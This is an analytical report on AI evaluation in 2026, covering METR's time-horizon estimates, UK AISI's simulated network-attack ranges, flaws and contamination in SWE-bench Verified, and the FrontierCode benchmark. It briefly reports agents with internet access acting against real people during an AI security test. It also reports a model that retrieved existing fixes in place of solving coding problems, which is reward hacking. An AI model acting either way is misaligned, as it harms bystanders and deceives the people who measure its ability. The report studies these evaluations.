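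Failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallower, as Barry's test with Opus 4.6 showed. They have so much influence because METR's fitting method adds up the logarithms of the likelihoods. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the total by ln 2, or about 0.7. If the predicted rate is 99.9%, a failure lowers it by ln 1000, or about 6.9, which is ten times as much. Results on tasks well beyond the model's horizon would normally offset such failures, but TH1.1 has almost no tasks that hard for the strongest models.

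Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the results for Opus 4.6. Some allowed for occasional failures even on the easiest tasks, and others assumed no particular formula. The resulting 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5, more than for most other models.

The most informative alternative to METR's method fits one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each. Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the missing results. The shared-slope method had the lowest error on both measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared-slope method did better than METR's on 11.

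Sharing the slope changes little for a model in the middle of the range, because its successes and failures fall on both sides of its horizon. Barry's figures imply that sharing the slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's straight and flexible curves nearly agree for the strongest models, but those curves all share a slope, so their agreement does not support the 12-hour estimate.

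Errors in the human times push the estimate in the same direction. Barry's rough correction for them cuts METR's 12-hour figure by more than a third, but the shared-slope figure by only 6%. In METR's note, four different formulas put Opus 4.6 between 6.8 and 7.9 hours after the correction, or between 5.1 and 5.6 hours if the public tasks are also left out. A method with no fixed formula sometimes gave no 50% horizon in these simulations because its curve never fell to 50%.

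This agreement is suggestive, but the correction is unreliable. It adds more noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to times with no noise. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled.

A simpler check capped every human time at eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Barry took this as evidence that badly exaggerated times for long tasks were not producing the high estimates. The horizons that remained above eight hours are extrapolations, because no task in the capped data is longer than that.

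Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original 14.5-hour estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Four RE-Bench problems had an especially large influence. Opus 4.5 had passed them on 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed them on 86% to 100%. A single fault in a task or its scorer would barely affect an estimate based on dozens of one-hour tasks, but it could change a strong model's horizon by several hours.

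These alternatives suggest that 12 hours was a poor single estimate for Opus 4.6, although most of them fall within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and so do not show that the interval was wrong. The curve that best predicted unseen results and the correction for noisy human times both gave estimates nearer to 8 hours. Estimates for earlier models generally changed less, so some of the apparent leap from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 probably came from the method of measurement.

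### Did the chart hide the uncertainty?

Critics argued in April that METR's chart misled readers about its precision. The top edge cut off the interval for Opus 4.6, hiding how wide and lopsided it was. The critics also objected that the total of 228 tasks makes the suite seem more informative than it is. People finish 82 of the tasks in less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on those is almost no help in determining whether its horizon is 8 hours or 40.

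The complaint about presentation is fair. METR had published the interval, but Lee describes finding it by hovering over the dot for Opus 4.6 on METR's page. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Someone looking only at the chart would have seen a dot well above the previous trend and could easily have missed that warning. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

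The critics also said that the intervals were too wide to separate models of plainly different ability. They cited GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, whose intervals overlap substantially. This argument is weaker, because two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR gives the models the same tasks. If its long tasks happen to be unusually easy, all the strong models' horizons will be too long. A uniform error in the human times also shifts the models' horizons together, as ErnestScribbler found.

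A made-up example shows how much this can help. Suppose two models have measured horizons of 6 and 12 hours, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Their 95% intervals, 2 to 18 hours and 4 to 36 hours, overlap heavily. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the second model's horizon to the first's would run from 0.4 to 9, and the model with the shorter measured horizon could easily be the better one. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.3, and METR could be fairly confident about which model was ahead.

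METR has not claimed that the benefit is this large. Kwa wrote in January that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Some choices also affect one model much more than the others, as leaving out the public tasks affected Opus 4.6.

In May, METR still believed that TH1.1 could distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, because such a model could pass more of the few remaining hard tasks. But METR did not think the results would be good enough to show how much more capable the model was, or to extend the trend.

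Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the TH1.1 chart. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on its page among the recent models without a horizon, but noted that it sometimes has to skip releases because staff time is limited. Kinniment and colleagues used a harder set of tasks for the new horizons they reported in November.

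## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are completed

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the last model METR added to its TH1.1 chart, was the first model to carry out a complete attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. By December, two newer models were completing attacks on a better protected network in every run that AISI did not have to cut short.

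### From single skills to whole networks

AISI's older hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a program can check. An AISI speaker said in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute committed early to automated tests, partly because it often has only a short time with a new model before release.

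Each exercise tests a narrow skill. AISI grades the exercises by the experience a person would need to complete them, from that of a technically trained novice to that of an expert with ten or more years in security. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

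A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, keep track of what each step revealed and recover when something fails. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to do all of this in one run. The range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

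AISI counts how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so it can rank models on a range that none of them can finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, which means the other seven averaged about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete runs.

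Steps are an uneven measure of progress because some are much harder than others, and a model that can't get past one never attempts the rest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step count whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. A similar problem arose in April with Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview failed to complete. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

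### Completions in April and May

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to finish The Last Ones. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first result, public by early May, as 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure was 3 of 10.

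Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each true completion rate, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Reported | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | by early May | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
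| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | mid-May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | mid-May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 completions against 6 about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower completions also suggest that the newer checkpoint was better, but they add only three more successes. Completion counts this small also can't reliably rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

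The results show that models can finish these ranges, and an attacker can try more than once. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time.

Because errors compound over a long task, a modest gain in per-step reliability can also turn an unsolved range into a solved one. Over 32 equally hard steps, a model that completed each step 90% of the time would finish 3% of its runs. At 96% per step it would finish 27%, and at 98% it would finish 52%. This helps explain how The Last Ones went from never being completed to being completed in most runs in about a month.

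### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each range run and found that Mythos Preview, like earlier models, was still improving at that limit.

Extra tokens help on a range because the model gets feedback from the network. When one route fails, a model with tokens left can review what it has found and try something else. A longer search uses more tokens but has no other downside on these ranges, because nobody is monitoring them and AISI doesn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm. On a monitored network, a longer search would also give defenders more chances to notice the intruder, so extra tokens may help less there.

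A score on a range should be reported with its token budget. A result of "22 of 32 steps" means 22 steps with 100 million tokens in AISI's scaffold, and a larger budget should be expected to produce more steps. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a small budget understates their advantage over older ones.

The cost of using the same number of tokens also varies widely between models. In its July comparison, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the closed models when each had the same number of tokens, but that comparison doesn't show how far it would get for the same money.

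### A time horizon that depends on a spending cap

AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to calculate a time horizon, so it uses its larger suite of narrow tasks instead. It focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes of expert work for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

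In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The new estimate raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. AISI called the change an acceleration, but its earlier estimates used even fewer models, so some of the difference may be a correction. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results and got a similar figure, 4.2 months.

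Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. The tests could not settle this. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. As with METR's suite, the strongest models' confidence intervals became very wide at the upper end.

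AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but the check didn't test the choice of tasks.

These results all come from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of the range budget. AISI reports that without this limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps a nearly saturated suite usable and lets AISI compare models from different years. But the resulting horizon describes what a model can do on a small budget, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. Because newer models gain the most from extra tokens, the capped trend also probably understates how fast ability has grown at larger budgets.

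Private tests saturated at a similar pace. At Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for leading developers, models' success rate on tasks rated hard rose from near zero to about 60% during 2025. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular describes even these tasks as mostly saturated for some recent models. It responded much as AISI had, by building longer scenarios, which no model it had tested could solve at the time.

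### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI drew a limited conclusion from the first completion of The Last Ones, writing that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The range starts with the model already connected, so it doesn't test how an attacker gets in. It also has no staff responding to the intrusion and lacks much of the defensive software that companies often run. A model can therefore get a full score even if its actions would alert a competent security team.

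The small number of environments also limits what the results can show. Even a hundred more runs on The Last Ones would show almost nothing about how models would perform on a network with different machines and different mistakes. For this reason, AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its narrow tasks.

A range can still be used to rank models after one of them first completes it. The Last Ones was still useful for this in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But AISI had warned in April that environments without defences would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models or show trends, and it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to an attack.

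### Zero Energy

AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and experts reviewed its design for security. AISI deliberately left a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

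Leaving out the planted path makes the range more realistic but makes failures harder to interpret. Builders who plant a path know that the range can be completed. Without one, they can't be sure until the first success. Before then, repeated failures could mean that the models are too weak or that the network has no exploitable route, which would be a false ceiling.

Two models completed the range the first time AISI used it, in tests reported on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time, although AISI said it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them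 to do.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Some news coverage contrasted those five months with the 5 hours 18 minutes of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The fastest run, which cost about $50, was also far from typical.

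| Model | Completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two models are indistinguishable by completion rate. Even a perfect 12 of 12 is consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, and 11 of 11 with one as low as 72%. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Evaluators can still rank models by time and cost after a range has saturated, but a lower price for the same attack doesn't show how much harder an attack the model could manage.

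The models also treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach on its ranges before, and it makes it less likely that the models were just repeating published methods. AISI believes the models can probably do more than the range required, but it can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

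The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it and responding, so the result still doesn't show whether a model could escape notice, keep its access or do real damage. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the runs to have started from an existing foothold. The next version will test entry from outside and movement within the network separately.

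The models had no internet access, which probably made the attack harder than a real one. AISI has reason to be cautious about internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during an evaluation, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October under tighter controls.

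Irregular's results suggest that the absence of a security team matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on every attempt at Irregular's short network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on every attempt at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Its evasion score was almost the same as the older model's, at 52% against 51%. The two models were at opposite extremes on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's advantage there probably did not come from being better at avoiding detection, so an active defence might have narrowed the gap.

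Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it could complete a network with much stronger protection than The Last Ones. These findings are compatible because the evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed measure comparable to hours of human work. Knowing only that a model beat a hardened network isn't enough to tell which real networks would resist it.

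AISI's newer ranges have not all saturated. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described results on three new ranges with stronger security than the originals. Kimi K3.1 Pro is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and anyone can download its weights. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a range named "Doing Life" in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference far too small to rank them. On the Zero Energy range, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a completion rate of zero, both Astra models had a rate of 100%, and no tested model fell in between.

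## SWE-bench Verified is abandoned before it reaches 100%

AISI built harder ranges because models had begun to complete the old ones, whereas OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was about 81%. OpenAI had created the benchmark, which had been the usual test of coding agents since 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

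### Real bugs and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each problem is a bug report or request that developers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds only if the changed code passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before and after the original fix, so they show whether the model has broken something else.

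Developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, and some reject other fixes that work just as well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. It had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

The leading models of early 2025 solved 40–52% of the problems, according to METR (2026). A year later, several had levelled off at around 80%. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores of 80.8% for that model, 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. One percentage point is only five problems, and Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 81.4% just by changing the prompt. METR's estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was more than double its estimate for Opus 4.5, yet their reported SWE-bench Verified scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

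### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One problem involves changing pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so the tests crash on a working fix that uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

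The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that had already given a strong model trouble. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected change on only one problem. This result and OpenAI's could both be right, since a test that would reject a correct fix doesn't change the outcome when the model's fix is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

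OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in training data. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI first saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

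OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns about each problem, varying its prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the problems, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any score.

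OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But the benchmark was OpenAI's own, and anyone can check OpenAI's examples against the public tests.

### A ceiling that misleads in both directions

Scores had been near 80%, but in April Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

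If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview passed about 470 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the faulty ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. Anthropic filtered out solutions that looked memorized and found that Mythos Preview kept its lead over Opus 4.6 however strict the filter was, so wholesale copying is unlikely to explain the lead. But the filter mainly checked for reproduced code and comments, so it might miss cases like the Django problem, where remembering the name of one parameter was enough.

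Broken tests in SWE-bench Verified make a model look weaker than it is, contamination makes it look stronger, and nobody knows the size of either error. Converting the score into a time horizon makes the uncertainty much larger.

In an online discussion, one commentator converted the two Claude models' SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. The method estimates how long the problems take people from the times at which developers saved their work. It then assumes that each model's success curve has the average slope of METR's curves, so that each score corresponds to one horizon. The estimates were 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. The commentator had never published the method, and warned that such figures could be anything unless the highest reachable score is known.

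The table applies the same kind of conversion to Opus 4.6 under different assumptions. The second row uses OpenAI's count of faulty problems, and the third uses a made-up figure of 50 remembered answers.

| Assumption | Success rate without the distortion | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 problems are sound and no answers leaked | 80.8% | 6 hours |
| 82 problems are impossible | 96.7% of the other 418 | more than 34 hours |
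| All problems are sound, but the model passed 50 only from memory | 70.8% | about 3 hours |

The same published score fits all three rows, and the longest horizon is more than ten times the shortest.

Moving to a newer benchmark of the same kind did not solve the problem. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that an incomplete fix can pass.

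Models can also look up answers during the test, even if they never saw them in training. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In 63% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked its access to the project's history and restricted its internet access.

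### What a passing change is worth

Even a sound test with no leaks checks only whether the code works. In a study published in March, METR found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would reject about half of the changes that pass. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them which changes came from a model.

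The finding already allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To measure it, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average.

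Besides changes that did not work properly, the maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions.

The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. However, METR made the comparison easier for the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might require. The study provides no direct evidence about models released in 2026.

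Time horizons depend heavily on the grading standard. METR calculated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when solutions had to pass the automatic tests, and about 8 minutes when maintainers had to approve them. Both figures are rough, because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond that range. METR could not tell whether horizons also grow more slowly under the stricter standard.

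### Grading by a maintainer's standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the developer lists the conditions a change must meet before the project could accept it. A change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets, including less important ones such as readability.

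The score depends on several kinds of checks. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Cognition also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. Other checks limit which files a change may touch and how large it may be. A language model judges code quality, and another tool uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names in the submitted solution. That should prevent failures like the one in pylint, where a correct fix failed because it used a different function name.

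Cognition keeps the tasks private to reduce contamination. In version 1.1, it also gives a score of zero to runs that use the internet unfairly, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

The first version did not stay difficult for long. In June, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 53.3% on version 1.1, although the revision means the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. It also separates models better. Eight models that scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 were spread over 28 points on version 2.0. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

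Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's own comparison. Fable and Carbon ran at different effort settings, which control how much computing a model uses on a task. Fable scored lower at its highest setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below it.

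The share of Fable's changes that maintainers would accept could be higher than its 49.1% score, but not lower. For example, if 60% of its changes met every blocking condition and those earned 82% of the available marks on average, the score would be about 49%.

OpenAI counted a SWE-bench problem as faulty if its tests checked for things outside the description. FrontierCode 2.0's stricter standard deliberately includes such tests. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the model is expected to find and fix both. Cognition argues that a good engineer could infer such requirements from the instructions and the existing code. That is reasonable for a repeated bug, but the task's author has to judge whether a requirement can fairly be inferred or should have been stated.

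FrontierCode's task authors can also be stricter than the projects' maintainers. In one task from the first version, a model has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking condition because it would cause problems if someone later altered the function. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found flaws in the original. FrontierCode therefore measures whether a careful maintainer should accept a change, which is a stricter standard than whether real maintainers do.

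Keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination but also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench. This matters because Cognition has its own model on the leaderboard. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, but the same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0. However, there is little sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. Kimi K3, the Chinese model from which Cognition built SWE-2, scored about six points lower than SWE-2 on both versions, so its score fell just as far.

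The highest realistic score on FrontierCode is also unknown. Each author must write sample solutions that score from 0 to 100%, so full marks should be possible for someone who knows the criteria. A contributor who doesn't know them might do much worse, and Lu and colleagues report no score for human contributors.

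## Why models outran the tests

METR, AISI and Cognition test different skills in different ways, yet strong models outgrew tests from all three within a year, so a fault in any one test can't explain it. It happened partly because of how companies now train and develop models, and partly because of how evaluators choose a test's difficulty.

### Training on work that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. This takes far more attempts than people could score, so it works best where a program can score them, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that the method works less well when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly, as when researchers decide what to study next. Benchmarks also rely on automatic scoring, so the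 easiest tasks to put in a benchmark are often the easiest to train on.

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight curves to each measure's history, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each curve predicted six months of results when fitted only to earlier ones.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit these measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

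The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. That would fit the idea that models improved fastest at what developers trained them to do. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. A program also scores the WeirdML problems, so the results can't show how fast models improved on work that no program can check.

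The timing doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause either. Developers began using more of it at about the same time as they began using more inference compute, which raises scores by itself, as AISI's token budgets showed.

Models don't always do well on tasks that can be scored automatically. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on waiting for something to happen and then responding, for instance by watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable role appeared. A program scores all 100 tasks, but the agents completed only 46% to 75% of them, depending on the model and the software around it. The strongest model in the comparison was GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, so newer models might do much better.

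Training on checkable tasks should make models more useful for similar work. It is less clear how far the gains extend to other work, and METR words its conclusions to reflect that. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly.

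### Fewer fatal mistakes per hour of work

Another likely cause is that small gains in reliability compound over long tasks, as on AISI's 32-step range. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

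S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Here λ is the hazard rate, the rate of fatal mistakes, and *T*₅₀ = ln 2/λ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

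*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Halving the hazard rate doubles all three horizons, which would explain why METR found that its 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace.

A mistake is fatal only if the agent doesn't repair it, so better error recovery lowers the hazard rate too. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour of human work. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, its 50% horizon is 6.9 hours. If it repairs 95%, the horizon doubles to 13.9 hours. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a benchmark of one-hour tasks would barely show the improvement.

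Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results. It can be written as

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values imply.

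| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

As models improved, *k* hardly changed. Progress came from a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. Ord suggested in 2025 that people have a lower *k* because they are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. If he is right, these results show no sign that agents are catching up in that ability.

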